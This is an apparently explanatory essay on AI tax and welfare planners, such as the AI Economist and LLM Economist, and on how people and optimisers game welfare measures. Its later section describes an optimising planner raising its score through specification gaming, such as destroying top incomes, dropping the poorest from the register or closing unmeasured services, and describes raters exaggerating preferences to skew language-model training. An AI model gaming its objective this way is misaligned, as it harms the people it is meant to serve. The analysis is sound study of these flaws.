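Here w is the average weight society puts on an extra coin for people who earn more than z, relative to 1 for the population as a whole. The number a is large when many people earn about z and few earn more. A higher rate at z then discourages many people and collects little from those above them. The elasticity, e, is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep of an extra coin rises by 1 per cent.

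With w = 0.4 and a = 1.5, the best rate is 31 per cent if the elasticity e is 0.87, but 12 per cent if e is 3. The best rate therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which economists find hard to measure.

Saez derived the formula for an economy in which everyone decides once how much to work and nobody's decision affects anyone else's. Zheng and colleagues first tested their planner in such an economy, with 100 agents and no trade. The tax rates it learned were nearly the same as the formula's, and the difference in welfare was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that the training method works where theory gives the answer.

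### Results in the trading economy

In the 2020 experiments, the planner maximised equality times productivity. Equality is 1 minus a Gini coefficient corrected for group size, and productivity is the total number of coins. The learned policy scored 16 per cent higher than the Saez tax. Compared with no tax, it raised equality by 47 per cent and lowered productivity by 11 per cent. Full redistribution gave almost perfect equality but scored much lower because it produced so few coins.

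The 2022 article adds a second objective, a weighted sum of utilities that it calls utilitarian, and a larger group of agents.

| Version | Objective | Agents | Gain over the Saez tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Equality times productivity | 4 | 16% |
| 2022 | Equality times productivity | 4 | over 12% |
| 2022 | Equality times productivity | 10 | 8.6% |
| 2022 | "Utilitarian" | 4 | over 8% |
| 2022 | "Utilitarian" | 10 | 2% |

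The later comparison is stricter. In 2020, the Saez tax used an elasticity estimated from the agents' recent incomes and tax rates. For the later versions, Zheng and colleagues tried a range of elasticities and kept the one that gave the Saez tax its best score. With four agents, the best elasticity was about 3, whereas a standard regression estimated 0.87. The change in method probably explains part of the fall from 16 to 12 per cent, though the simulated economy also changed between versions.

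Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap between the two elasticities to trade. When the planner raises the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the best builder buys less wood and stone. Prices fall, and the two least skilled agents earn less, even though both make far less than 204 coins a year. The Saez formula leaves out these effects, but a planner that learns from the whole economy can account for them.

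The comparison on equality times productivity still favours the planner, because Saez derived his formula for weighted sums of utilities and only its elasticity was tuned to equality times productivity. The gains of 8 and 2 per cent are the fairer test. The choice of objective also affects how the older policies rank. The Saez tax always beat the US schedule on weighted utility, but the US schedule often won on equality times productivity, especially with ten agents.

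### The schedules it learned

The planner's tax rates neither rise nor fall steadily with income. The table compares the US schedule with the pattern that the 2022 planner learned for four agents.

| Coins earned in a year | US federal rate | Learned rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 9.7 | 10% | Raised during training |
| 9.7 to 39.5 | 12% | Among the lowest |
| 39.5 to 84.2 | 22% | Among the highest |
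| 84.2 to 160.7 | 24% | Among the highest |
| 160.7 to 204.1 | 32% | Among the lowest |
| 204.1 to 510.3 | 35% | Among the lowest |
| Above 510.3 | 37% | Low |

The 2020 planner also kept rates low between 160 and 510 coins, but it taxed income above 510 more heavily than either the US schedule or the Saez tax. The second paper does not support a high top rate, though the first could be read as evidence for one.

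Under the 2022 schedule, the most skilled agent transferred 46 per cent more to the others than under the comparison policies. Incomes above 510 coins became 92 per cent less common, and those between 204 and 510 at least 64 per cent more common. The planner still outperformed the comparison policies even though agents learned to avoid tax by moving income between years.

Repeated training runs in the same economy produced similar schedules, so the odd shape is not an accident of one run. But the schedule changed greatly when agents started in different places or when the objective changed. With ten agents, overall rates were lower under equality times productivity than under weighted utility. Zheng and colleagues say that the economies are too complex for an intuitive explanation of these schedules. That would be a serious drawback for a real tax, since taxpayers and legislators would want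 to know why someone on 100,000 dollars faces a higher marginal rate than someone on 200,000.

### A trial with people

In the 2020 paper, Zheng and colleagues also tested a learned schedule on people, recruiting workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants played a simplified version of the game in groups of four, under four tax policies in random order. Each received 5 dollars plus a bonus of up to 10 dollars that depended on their utility in the game.

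The game had no trading because none of the trading screens proved usable, and building was the only action that took effort. Zheng and colleagues fixed the tax schedule in advance, choosing one with high rates on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, which they called "Camelback" for its shape. They divided all the bracket limits by three because human players earned less than the trained agents.

The Camelback schedule did about as well as the Saez tax on equality times productivity, and significantly better than no tax. It significantly outperformed all three alternatives on a sum of utilities weighted towards those with the fewest coins, so its clearest success was on a measure the 2020 planner had not been trained to maximise.

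It is encouraging that a schedule from a simulation worked at all with people, who behaved quite differently from the trained agents. Some blocked others' access to resources or trapped them in corners. But Zheng and colleagues excluded the 14 games out of 125 in which the group earned fewer than 1,000 coins, in order to remove games disrupted by lost connections and inactive players. Taxes can also affect total earnings, which are one of the two factors in the main score. If a schedule sometimes led people to give up, excluding these games would have hidden some of the damage.

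### The richest agent counts for nothing

Equality times productivity looks like a balance between two goals, but simple algebra on the published definitions turns it into a weighted sum of coins. Rank the N agents from poorest to richest and let k be an agent's rank. The size-corrected Gini multiplied by the total is the sum of (2k − N − 1) / (N − 1) times each agent's coins. Subtracting this from the total leaves

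equality × productivity = Σₖ [2(N − k) / (N − 1)] xₖ

where xₖ is the number of coins that agent k has. The score is therefore a generalized Gini function. For four agents, the weights are 2, 4/3, 2/3 and 0. The next table compares them with the weights for total income times 1 minus the ordinary Gini, which is Sen's welfare function multiplied by the number of agents.

| Agent | Equality times productivity | With the ordinary Gini |
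|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 2 | 1.75 |
| Second | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| Third | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Richest | 0 | 0.25 |

If four agents end with (20, 30, 40, 60), equality is 0.71, productivity is 150 and the score is 107. If the richest agent has 600 coins instead, productivity rises to 690, equality drops to 0.15 and the score is still 107. The planner's score stays the same whether that agent gains coins or has them destroyed, as long as it keeps at least the third agent's 40. The objective therefore satisfies only the weak form of the Pareto principle.

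Under equality times productivity, the richest agent's work can still raise the planner's score, because that agent pays taxes and buys wood and stone. When it pays one more coin in tax and the planner shares the coin equally among all four agents, the score rises by 1. The Saez formula treats a group in the same way when the group's own gains have no weight (w = 0), and the best rate is then the one that collects the most revenue.

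The size correction causes this, as it did in the three-person version of Sen's function. The published experiments had only four or ten agents, so the ignored agent was a quarter or a tenth of the population. With only two agents, the score would be twice the poorer agent's coins, which is maximin.

The objective also leaves out effort. An agent that earns 100 coins in half a day counts as much as one that needs the whole day. A planner trained on this objective can therefore score higher by getting agents to work more, even if they would prefer the free time.

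### Weights that move with income

The second objective multiplies each agent's utility by a weight proportional to 1/C, scaled so that the weights add to 1. In the 2020 paper, Zheng and colleagues listed "utilitarian" weights, equal to 1 for everyone, separately from inverse-income weights. The later versions call the inverse-income objective utilitarian, although it gives priority to the poor, which utilitarians reject. The utility function already makes a coin worth more to a poor agent, and the weights favour poor agents again.

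A worse problem is that the weights depend on how many coins each agent has, so the planner's decisions can change them. Suppose one agent has 1 coin and another has 20, ignoring effort. Their utilities are 0 and 11.7. The richer agent's weight is 1/21, so the score is 0.56. If the richer agent gets another 20 coins and the poorer one still has 1, the richer agent's utility rises to 20.9, but its weight falls to 1/41 and the score falls to 0.51.

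The score falls even though one agent has gained and nobody has lost, so the objective violates even the weak form of the Pareto principle. A planner could raise its score by destroying the 20 extra coins. With two agents and no effort, extra coins for the richer agent lower the score once that agent has about 11 times as many coins as the poorer one. Below that ratio, they raise it.

Inverse-income weights make sense as the value of one more coin at a given moment, which is how the Saez formula uses them. The problem comes from multiplying an agent's whole utility by a weight that shrinks as the agent gets richer. If the weights stayed at 20/21 and 1/21, the richer agent's gain would raise the score from 0.56 to almost 1. A designer who wants an extra coin to be worth 1/C can use Nash welfare instead, with a small floor because agents start with no coins.

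The flaw also affects how to read the reported gains. Equality times productivity is measured in coins, so a 12 per cent gain is equivalent on that score to giving every agent 12 per cent more coins. The weighted sum of utilities, by contrast, has no natural zero. Adding 100 to everyone's utility would change no decision, but it would turn an 8 per cent rise from 100 to 108 into a 4 per cent rise from 200 to 208. The reported 8 per cent gain therefore shows that the planner did better than the Saez tax on this score, but not by how much in any meaningful unit.

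The trained planner could only set tax rates, and the revenue always went back to the agents. These flaws don't show that it destroyed coins or held back the richest agent for no reason. A planner with more powers would have more ways to exploit the same flaws.

### How far the results reach

Zheng and colleagues do not present their tax schedules as advice for real governments. They point out that the simulation is not grounded in real-world data, has few agents and assumes that everyone rationally pursues their own utility. They also warn that someone could manipulate a larger future version to increase inequality and use the AI system's apparent authority to justify the result. They published the code, which lets others inspect the assumptions.

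With only four agents, one skilled builder buys most of the materials that the other three sell, so a tax on that builder affects the whole market. Few taxpayers in a real country have such influence. The planner's lead over the Saez tax was smaller with ten agents than with four on both objectives. This is a reason not to assume that the lead would last in a large population, though it doesn't prove that the lead would vanish, because the two economies also differed in other ways.

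The economy also lacks much of what real tax policy deals with, including employers, inheritance and public services on which the planner could spend revenue. The planner's advantage over the Saez tax holds within these limits. The experiments are stronger evidence for the method than for any particular tax rate. The method can handle trade and repeated decisions, which most formulas cannot.

### Language models as planners

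Later work has replaced the specially trained planner with a general language model. *Large Legislative Models* (2024) reports that pre-trained language models made better policy than earlier reinforcement learning methods in three simulated environments, and needed less experience.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses language models for the workers as well as the planner. Its main experiments have 100 workers, whose earning power follows a distribution fitted to 2023 US census data. Each worker has a short biography, such as a start-up founder who resents high taxes or a teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more, and decides how many hours to work. The planner is given a list of the best tax schedules so far and their scores, and proposes changes of up to 20 percentage points to the rate in each bracket. Its underlying model stays fixed during the experiment. The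 workers have a simulated year of 128 steps to adapt to each change before the next one.

In an experiment with the seven US brackets, the planner's schedule scored 93 per cent higher than the actual US rates. Karten and colleagues claim in their abstract that the planner also improved on Saez solutions, but their results do not support this. A schedule labelled Saez scored 114 per cent above the US rates in the same experiment, and the Saez schedule also outscored the planner's in a simpler three-bracket economy. Both Saez schedules were found by starting from the language model's solution and improving it, so they test how much that solution could still be improved. They do not show that an economist using only the formula would have done better.

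The gain of 93 per cent also depends on an unusual measure of utility. A language model judged from each worker's biography whether they would be satisfied with the taxes. Dissatisfied workers lost a fixed amount of utility, set so that a rate out of line in a single bracket would halve it. For one worker the paper describes in detail, this penalty had almost disappeared by the final year. Some of the gain may therefore come from matching the opinions written into the biographies rather than from higher incomes or shorter hours.

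The social objective divides each worker's utility by their income before tax and adds up the results. This repeats the AI Economist's inverse-income weighting, but the published formula does not scale the weights to add up to 1, which makes the problem worse. Under the AI Economist's utility function, with no tax and no effort, doubling every worker's income from 20 to 40 lowers each worker's contribution to the score from 0.59 to 0.52. The score falls by 11 per cent even though everyone is better off. With scaled weights, it would have risen.

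A planner with this objective could gain by discouraging work, since lower pre-tax earnings mean larger weights. The distribution of pre-tax incomes stayed stable while after-tax incomes became more equal, so Karten and colleagues' planner does not seem to have done this. But the weighting makes large percentage gains over the US schedule easy to achieve. A given rise in utility counts 20 times as much for a worker earning $10,000 as for one earning $200,000, and Congress did not set US rates with that objective in mind.

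## How the governed game the measure

High-earning workers in the AI Economist's simulation learned to pack their work into some tax years and rest in others. Zheng and colleagues call this tax gaming, as distinct from tax evasion, which means not reporting income. The simulated workers could not evade taxes because the simulation recorded all their income. Outside a simulation, people can do both, and which one benefits them more depends on the formula that governs them.

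### Moving income between years

Suppose the tax is 40 per cent on the first 100 coins a worker earns in a year and 10 per cent on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 in each of two years pays 40 each year, for a total of 80. A worker who earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second pays 40 on the first 100 and 10 on the rest, for a total of 50. Both earn 200 over the two years, but the second pays 30 less.

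If the rates are reversed, to 10 per cent on the first 100 coins and 40 per cent above that, the steady worker pays 20 coins in tax and the worker who bunches income pays 50. Workers therefore gain from bunching income when marginal rates fall as income rises, and from spreading it out when marginal rates rise.

Zheng and colleagues measured the gaming by comparing the tax each agent paid with the tax it would have paid if it had earned its average income every year. They found no gaming under the US schedule, whose rates never fall as income rises. The learned schedule for four agents taxed high incomes at lower rates than middle incomes, so a skilled builder could pay less tax by concentrating its income in a few years. The planner lost more revenue as gaming increased, but it still collected more than the other tax policies did.

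Bunching reduced tax revenue, and the planner's training took that loss into account. It did not falsify the planner's score, which depends on the coins each agent really had. A tax on average income over two years would remove the advantage in the example, since 0 and 200 average 100 and the bill is again 80. Without averaging, people who control when they are paid benefit. A consultant can send an invoice in January instead of December, while most employees have no such choice.

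### A different lie for each welfare function

A planner that shares out goods often has to ask people how much they would benefit. Suppose it divides 12 units between two people who each truly benefit by 1 per unit. If both report honestly and the planner splits ties equally, each gets 6 units. The table shows how many units one person gets by lying while the other stays honest. In the last column, each person already owns 2 units, and the liar hides theirs.

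| Welfare function | Honest | Reports half the benefit | Reports double the benefit | Hides 2 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Sen's function | 6 | 8 | 4 | 7 |
| Nash welfare | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Maximin | 6 | 8 | 4 | 7 |

If the planner maximises the sum of reported benefits, all the units go to whoever claims the greater benefit per unit, so a slight exaggeration can win everything. Under maximin, the planner equalises reported benefits, so people gain by understating how much they benefit. Someone who claims only half a unit of benefit per unit gets 8 units, while someone who reports a full unit of benefit gets 4.

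Sen's function gives the worse-off of two people three times the weight of the better-off, and a person can gain by either understating or overstating their benefit. Understating raises the liar's share, which approaches 9 units as the reported benefit falls towards a third of the true benefit. Below a third, the planner judges the liar too inefficient to help and gives the other person everything. Someone who claims more than three times their true benefit gets all 12 units.

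Under Nash welfare, people gain nothing by scaling their reported benefit up or down, because rescaling one person's utility does not change how Nash welfare ranks outcomes. For power means in general, the planner gives out shares in proportion to the reported benefit raised to the power p/(1 − p). This exponent is positive when p is between 0 and 1, so exaggerating helps, and negative when p is below 0, so understating helps. Nash welfare is the case p = 0, where the exponent is zero and the reports do not affect the shares.

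Any objective that gives more to people who seem to have less gives them some reason to hide what they already have. This works under Nash welfare as well as maximin. The planner sees one person with nothing and another with 2 units, so it evens them out by giving the first person 7 of the 12 units and the second 5. The sum is immune to this lie because it doesn't depend on who is worse off.

Nash welfare also becomes open to gaming when there is more than one good. Suppose two people share a field and a boat, both divisible. Iris values the field at 8 and the boat at 2, and Jon values them at 2 and 8. If both report honestly, maximizing Nash welfare gives Iris the field and Jon the boat. If Iris claims to value the field at 4 and the boat at 6, she gets the field and a sixth of the boat. By their true values, her share rises from 8 to 8.3 and Jon's falls from 8 to 6.7.

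When everyone lies, the planner may learn nothing. Suppose the planner divides 12 units between two people, and the first truly gets a benefit of 1 per unit while the second gets 3. If both report honestly, maximizing the sum gives all 12 units to the second person, for a total benefit of 36. Maximin gives 9 units to the first and 3 to the second, so each has a benefit of 9. If both people report the highest figure the planner accepts, or both report the lowest, their reports are equal and each gets 6 units. The total benefit is then 24, compared with 36 under the honest sum, and the worse-off person has a benefit of 6, compared with 9 under honest maximin.

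### A poverty score in Colombia

In the early 1990s the Colombian government began a Census of the Poor to decide who should receive social benefits. Interviewers visited households in poorer neighbourhoods, and a formula turned their answers about housing, utilities, education and family circumstances into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examines the records of about 18 million people whom municipal governments interviewed between 1994 and 2003.

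At first, many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose sharply before the mayoral elections of 1997. Some time after July of that year, the central government gave municipal officials the formula. From 1998 onwards, the records show many people just below the cutoff of 47 and far fewer just above it, and this drop grew over time. Camacho and Conover applied the same formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, which had no benefits at stake, and found no such drop.

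They also looked for groups of families in the same municipality and month with almost identical answers. One municipality recorded about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions. In total they flagged about 415,000 people, of whom 97 per cent were below the cutoff, compared with half of the people in the 1993 survey.

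Most of the tampering seems to have changed the answers rather than the final scores. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, they found the same drop at 47, so an auditor who only checked the arithmetic would have found little wrong.

Local politicians, rather than families, often seem to have been responsible. The drop was larger in municipalities with closely fought mayoral elections, but only in records from the six months before a vote, which suggests that politicians were trading low scores for support. Camacho and Conover do not rule out lying by families, and mention anecdotes about people hiding assets or borrowing and lending children. A planner may therefore have to guard against manipulation by the officials who collect its data as well as by the people the data describe.

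Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that about three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of about 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. Whether this was a loss to society depends on who those people were. If the formula had wrongly excluded many poor families, lowering their scores corrected its mistakes. Camacho and Conover consider this possibility, but point out that money spent on people with political connections could have gone to others who were truly below the line.

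A hard cutoff makes small lies very profitable. A family with a score of 48, just above the cutoff, gains the whole benefit by lowering its score one point, while a family at 30 already qualifies and gains nothing by lowering its score further. If the benefit shrank gradually as the score rose, a family would gain much less from each point, but many more families would have some reason to lower their scores.

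A nationwide experiment in Indonesia suggests that people misreport what they own more readily than they change what they buy. Lying is easy if nobody checks the answers, whereas going without a television is a daily sacrifice. The government used a census of 25 million households to decide who should receive aid, and in randomly chosen provinces it added questions about flat-screen televisions and mobile-phone SIM cards. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, in *The (Lack Of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, report that households in those provinces reported owning fewer televisions in a separate survey six months later, though the effect then faded. Television sales did not change.

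### Rules that anticipate manipulation

The Colombian government wrote a new formula for its second Census of the Poor, which began in 2003, and kept the formula secret. Secrecy is effective only until someone leaks the formula or works it out. It also prevents people from challenging a decision, and the European Union's data protection law requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems.

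An alternative is to publish a rule that still works when people respond to it. Computer scientists have studied this problem under the name strategic classification since a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. The designer announces a rule, and people then spend money or effort to change the features it uses. The designer looks for the rule that will work best after people have responded, even if another rule fits the original data better.

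A simple model shows how much people will change their behaviour. Suppose a rule pays β for each unit of some behaviour, and moving d units away from one's natural level costs c × d²/2. People keep going until the next unit would cost as much as it earns, which happens at d = β/c. With β = 2, someone with c = 4 moves by 0.5 and someone with c = 1 moves by 2. Their scores rise by β × d, which is 1 for the first person and 4 for the second.

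Gaming raises a person's score by β²/c, where β is the weight the rule puts on a behaviour and c is how hard that person finds it to fake. If c were the same for everyone, the designer could subtract the same amount from every score and lose nothing. When c differs between people, the score partly measures how good they are at gaming. Halving the weight cuts the distortion to a quarter, so a robust rule puts less weight on behaviours that are easy to fake.

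Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) built such a rule in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* and first tested it in a simulation where some people could manipulate ten times as easily as others. An ordinary regression had an average squared error of 0.27 when people behaved naturally and 3,961 once they responded to the rule. The robust rule's error was 9.2 when people behaved naturally and 1.9 once they responded. Retraining the ordinary rule on the manipulated data, as companies often do, also worked eventually, with errors of 626, 8.4 and 4.4 after the first three rounds and 2.1 after a hundred. The robust rule is much less accurate than the ordinary one if nobody games it, so a designer has to judge how likely people are to respond. It also needs reasonable estimates of c. When the designer assumed values of c twice as high as the true ones and ignored links between behaviours,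 the error was 10.8.

Their field experiment took place in Nairobi, where 1,557 people installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. Lenders in Kenya use similar data to decide who gets a loan. The experiment had three stages:

1. In some weeks, participants had no incentive to change anything, which showed their natural behaviour.
2. In others, the app paid them for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text message sent. Their responses revealed how costly each behaviour was to change.
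3. Finally, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about ten dollars) to people whom it classified as, for example, high-income earners. It assigned each person at random to a standard rule or a robust one, and either disclosed the rule or kept it secret.

Text messages were far easier to manipulate than calls. High earners sent fewer texts, so the standard rule for income deducted 0.395 cents for each outgoing text, while the robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation 2.5 times as easy as someone at the 10th.

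The next table gives the typical error in dollars, pooled over rules that classified people by income, intelligence and phone activity. The average payment was about 3 dollars.

| Rule | Kept secret | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.00 | 4.93 |
| Robust | 3.80 | 4.31 |

Disclosure raised the standard rule's error by 23 per cent. Björkegren and colleagues put the loss from transparency at no more than 8 per cent with their method, but that figure compares the disclosed robust rule with the secret standard one. Disclosure raised the robust rule's own error by 13 per cent. When both rules were disclosed, the robust rule had the lower error.

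The evidence is weaker for income, the target closest to a planner's concerns. The robust rule's error after disclosure was 3.66 dollars, against 3.87 for the standard rule, and each figure is based on fewer than a hundred person-weeks. Phone use explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in income to begin with, so no rule based on it could have targeted the poor well. These figures come from the 2020 version of the paper, which Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight have since revised as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

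Prediction error also leaves out the waste that manipulation causes, which a social planner should count. Every text message that someone sends only to look richer wastes time and airtime, even if the rule corrects for it perfectly. However, some responses are worth encouraging, as when students learn the subject to raise their exam scores. Manipulation can even make decisions more accurate if the people a programme wants to reach can change the measured behaviour more easily than others can.

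### What truthfulness costs

A stronger protection is to use a strategyproof rule, meaning that reporting the truth is at least as good for each person as any lie, whatever the others report. Giving both people 6 units without asking them anything is strategyproof. But if one gets a benefit of 3 per unit and the other gets 1, the total benefit is 24, whereas giving all 12 units to the first person would produce 36.

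When the objective is the sum of benefits, payments can give people a reason to report their benefits honestly. In a method that goes back to the economist William Vickrey, each person pays for the loss they impose on the others. The person with a benefit of 3 per unit gets all 12 units and pays 12, which is what the units would have been worth to the other person. Exaggerating no longer helps, because someone with a true benefit of 0.5 per unit who exaggerated to win the units would pay 12 for units worth 6 to them.

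The planner must not give the money to the other person, who could then raise the bill by overstating their own benefit. If the planner throws it away, the two people together have 36 − 12 = 24, no more than equal shares would have given them. The method does better if someone outside the group can use the money. It also assumes that everyone can pay and that a unit of money is worth the same to each of them, which is hardly true when some are rich and others poor.

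No such payment can make people report truthfully under maximin. If the other person reports a benefit of 1, someone who reports 0.5 gets 8 units and someone who reports 1 gets 6. To stop a person with a true benefit of 1 from claiming 0.5, the planner must charge at least 2 more for the larger share. But the two extra units are worth only 1 to a person whose true benefit is 0.5, so that person would claim 1 instead. A maximin planner therefore has to check people's circumstances itself, for example by inspecting homes or medical records.

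Where money can't be used, as in school admissions, designers use rankings instead. Suppose three pupils apply to three schools with one place each. Ada prefers South, then North, then West. Bo and Cleo prefer North, then South, then West. North gives priority to Ada, then Cleo, then Bo. South gives priority to Bo, then Ada, then Cleo.

Boston's public schools used to make each acceptance final at once, which rewarded parents who knew how to rank schools strategically. If Ada, Bo and Cleo all rank the schools honestly, Ada gets South, Cleo gets North and Bo gets West, his last choice. Bo would have got South if he had listed it first, because he has priority there.

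Under deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1962, schools hold applicants only provisionally:

1. Ada applies to South, and Bo and Cleo apply to North. North holds Cleo and rejects Bo.
2. Bo applies to South, which prefers him and drops Ada.
3. Ada applies to North, which prefers her and drops Cleo.
4. South rejects Cleo too, so she goes to West.

Bo gets South without having to lie, and no pupil can gain by misreporting under this rule. But Ada, at North, and Bo, at South, would each rather have the other's place. A swap would help both and leave Cleo where she is. The rule forbids it because Cleo has priority over Bo at North. After the swap, Cleo and North would each prefer the other to what they were given, which is what makes an outcome unstable. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) cites earlier research finding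 that about 5 per cent of pupils in New York City could have had a school they preferred.

A modified version, efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, makes such swaps but no longer guarantees that honesty is always best. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if people may rank three or more options in any order, and every option must be able to win, the only rule with that guarantee that doesn't use chance or payments is to let one person decide. The result doesn't apply to deferred acceptance because each pupil cares only about their own place.

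People do not always tell the truth even when it is their best strategy, so a guarantee that honesty is best is of limited use if they do not understand or trust it. In laboratory experiments with deferred acceptance, 30 to 70 per cent of participants report their true rankings. In one experiment, 45 to 55 per cent did so under deferred acceptance and 65 to 70 per cent did so under a modified version, where lying can sometimes help.

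### Language models that report for people

People may increasingly rely on AI systems to report their preferences. Hoshino and colleagues gave language-model agents preferences to represent and placed them in simulated markets for jobs, high schools and nurseries. They ran 100 trials of each set-up, with five agents on each side of the market. Every agent knew all the others' preferences, which makes profitable lies easiest to find. Markets with a central matching rule generally produced more stable and efficient results than those where agents negotiated freely.

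The agents told the truth far more often than people do under both versions of deferred acceptance. Hoshino and colleagues had predicted this for the original version, but they expected agents to lie more than people under the modified one because they assumed agents would act strategically. They also found that top trading cycles, a strategyproof rule in which participants exchange their priorities, did not always produce more honesty than the modified version. The agents' honesty therefore does not seem to come from working out when lying would benefit them. It may be a habit from their training, and if so it could disappear in agents trained to get their users the best places. The workers in the AI Economist started with no tax tricks and learned them because the tricks were profitable.

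Strategic reports can also affect how language models are trained. Developers often ask raters which of two answers is better and fit utilities to their choices. In the most common statistical model, a rater who picks one answer over another 73 per cent of the time has a utility gap of 1 between them, and one who picks it 95 per cent of the time has a gap of about 3. If the developer then adds up utilities across raters, as *The Sign Estimator* recommends, a rater whose honest rate is 73 per cent can almost triple the weight of that preference by picking the favoured answer 95 per cent of the time. This is the same exaggeration that wins all 12 units under the sum. Paid raters have little reason to exaggerate, but a political group or a company whose products the model might recommend has more reason to do so.

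Taking the median is a possible defence when raters disagree about a single setting, such as how cautious answers should be on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose five raters want 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The average is 5, and the rater who wants 7 can pull it up to 5.6 by claiming to want 10. The median is also 5, and it stays there if that rater reports any number above 5. If each rater prefers settings closer to their own ideal, nobody can gain by lying when the median is used.

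But the median ignores how far the outvoted raters are from it. If three raters want 4 and two want 10, the median is 4 and the average is 6.4. Suppose each rater's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the outcome and their ideal. The total is then 72 at the median and 43.2 at the average, so using the median to guarantee honest reports makes total dissatisfaction two-thirds higher than if the developer could trust the raters and use the average.

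## How the optimiser games the measure

The planner can game the score even when everyone reports honestly. It can do so without any intent to cheat, because training can settle on whatever raises the score most easily, even if that is useless or harmful to the people the planner is supposed to serve.

### Four ways to raise a score

Destroying income at the top can improve any of the inequality indices, but it lowers total income, Sen's function and Nash welfare. Maximin and equality times productivity neither reward nor discourage it, because both give the richest person no weight. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a version of maximin that also gives a small positive weight to everyone above the poorest person. With weights of 1, 0.01 and 0.01 on incomes of (10, 20, 30), destroying 10 of the richest person's income lowers the score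 from 10.5 to 10.4, so the planner has a slight reason to avoid it.

A planner can also lower the Gini by dropping the poorest person from the count. Incomes of (1, 10, 10) have a Gini of 0.29. If the person with 1 disappears from the register, the remaining (10, 10) has a Gini of 0, although nobody has gained anything. A real planner might do this by making registration harder or by driving poor residents into another district. Most welfare functions also reward the removal. Sen's function rises from 5 to 10, maximin from 1 to 10, and equality times productivity from 12 to 20. Total income falls from 21 to 20, so using it as the objective blocks this exploit but rewards adding people. The result for the product of incomes depends on the unit. Here it is 100 both before and after, but in units a tenth the size it would fall from 100,000 to 10,000.

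The planner can also move value into or out of goods that nobody measures. Suppose it gives the richest of three people a rent-free flat worth 10 in place of 10 of income. Recorded incomes change from (10, 20, 30) to (10, 20, 20), and the Gini falls although everyone is as well off as before. Welfare functions do not rise in this case, since recorded income has fallen, but they do rise when the planner replaces unmeasured goods with income. Suppose all three people use a public service worth 6 to each, and the planner closes it and pays each person 4 in cash. Recorded incomes rise from (10, 20, 30) to (14, 24, 34), but each person is 2 worse off once the service is counted.

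A planner scored on the number of people below a poverty line has the same incentive as one that counts how many people have enough: it favours those who are easiest to lift over the line. Suppose the line is 10, four people have (2, 5, 8, 9), and the planner has 3 to spend. Giving 2 to the person on 8 and 1 to the person on 9 halves the number of poor people, while giving all 3 to the poorest leaves it at four. A planner scored on the total shortfall has no reason to prefer either plan, since both cut it from 16 to 13. If each person's shortfall is squared before adding, the planner will help the poorest first, because that lowers the total from 94 to 55, while helping the two nearest the line lowers it only to 89. The economists François Bourguignon and Gary Fields showed in 1990 that the best way to spend an anti-poverty budget depends on the poverty measure.

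The next table shows how these exploits change five measures, with improvements in bold. The last row compares helping the two people nearest the poverty line with helping the poorest.

| Exploit | Gini | Total | Sen's function | Nash welfare (geometric mean) | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the top | **0.22 → 0.13** | 60 → 50 | 15.6 → 14.4 | 18.2 → 15.9 | 10 → 10 |
| Drop the poorest | **0.29 → 0** | 21 → 20 | **5 → 10** | **4.6 → 10** | **1 → 10** |
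| Close an unmeasured service | **0.22 → 0.19** | **60 → 72** | **15.6 → 19.6** | **18.2 → 22.5** | **10 → 14** |
| Help those near the line, not the poorest | 0.14 → 0.27 | 27 → 27 | 5.8 → 4.9 | 6.5 → 5.6 | 5 → 2 |

A welfare function blocks the destruction of income if it strictly satisfies the Pareto principle, and the neglect of the poorest if it strictly satisfies the transfer principle. Changing the function does much less to prevent the other two exploits, because they depend on which people and goods the outcome vector includes.

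### A benchmark that a simple rule wins

Designers sometimes multiply equality by output, hoping to rule out strategies that raise one and neglect the other. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses such a product to rank 20 language models. Each model plays the mayor of a small town and assigns tasks, one at a time, to 12 recipients, which are smaller language models of varying ability. The tasks come in 63 sequences of 50 and are mathematics problems and questions that require combining several facts. The mayor can reassign a task if a recipient fails it.

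The score is (1 − Gini) × return on cost, where the Gini measures how unevenly the mayor has distributed tasks and the return is correct answers per unit of computing cost. Shi and colleagues also tested four simple rules.

| Who assigns the tasks | 1 − Gini | Return on cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: only recipients with the highest returns | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
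| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Rule: random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Rule: one of the six with the highest returns | 0.534 | 34.25 | 17.01 |

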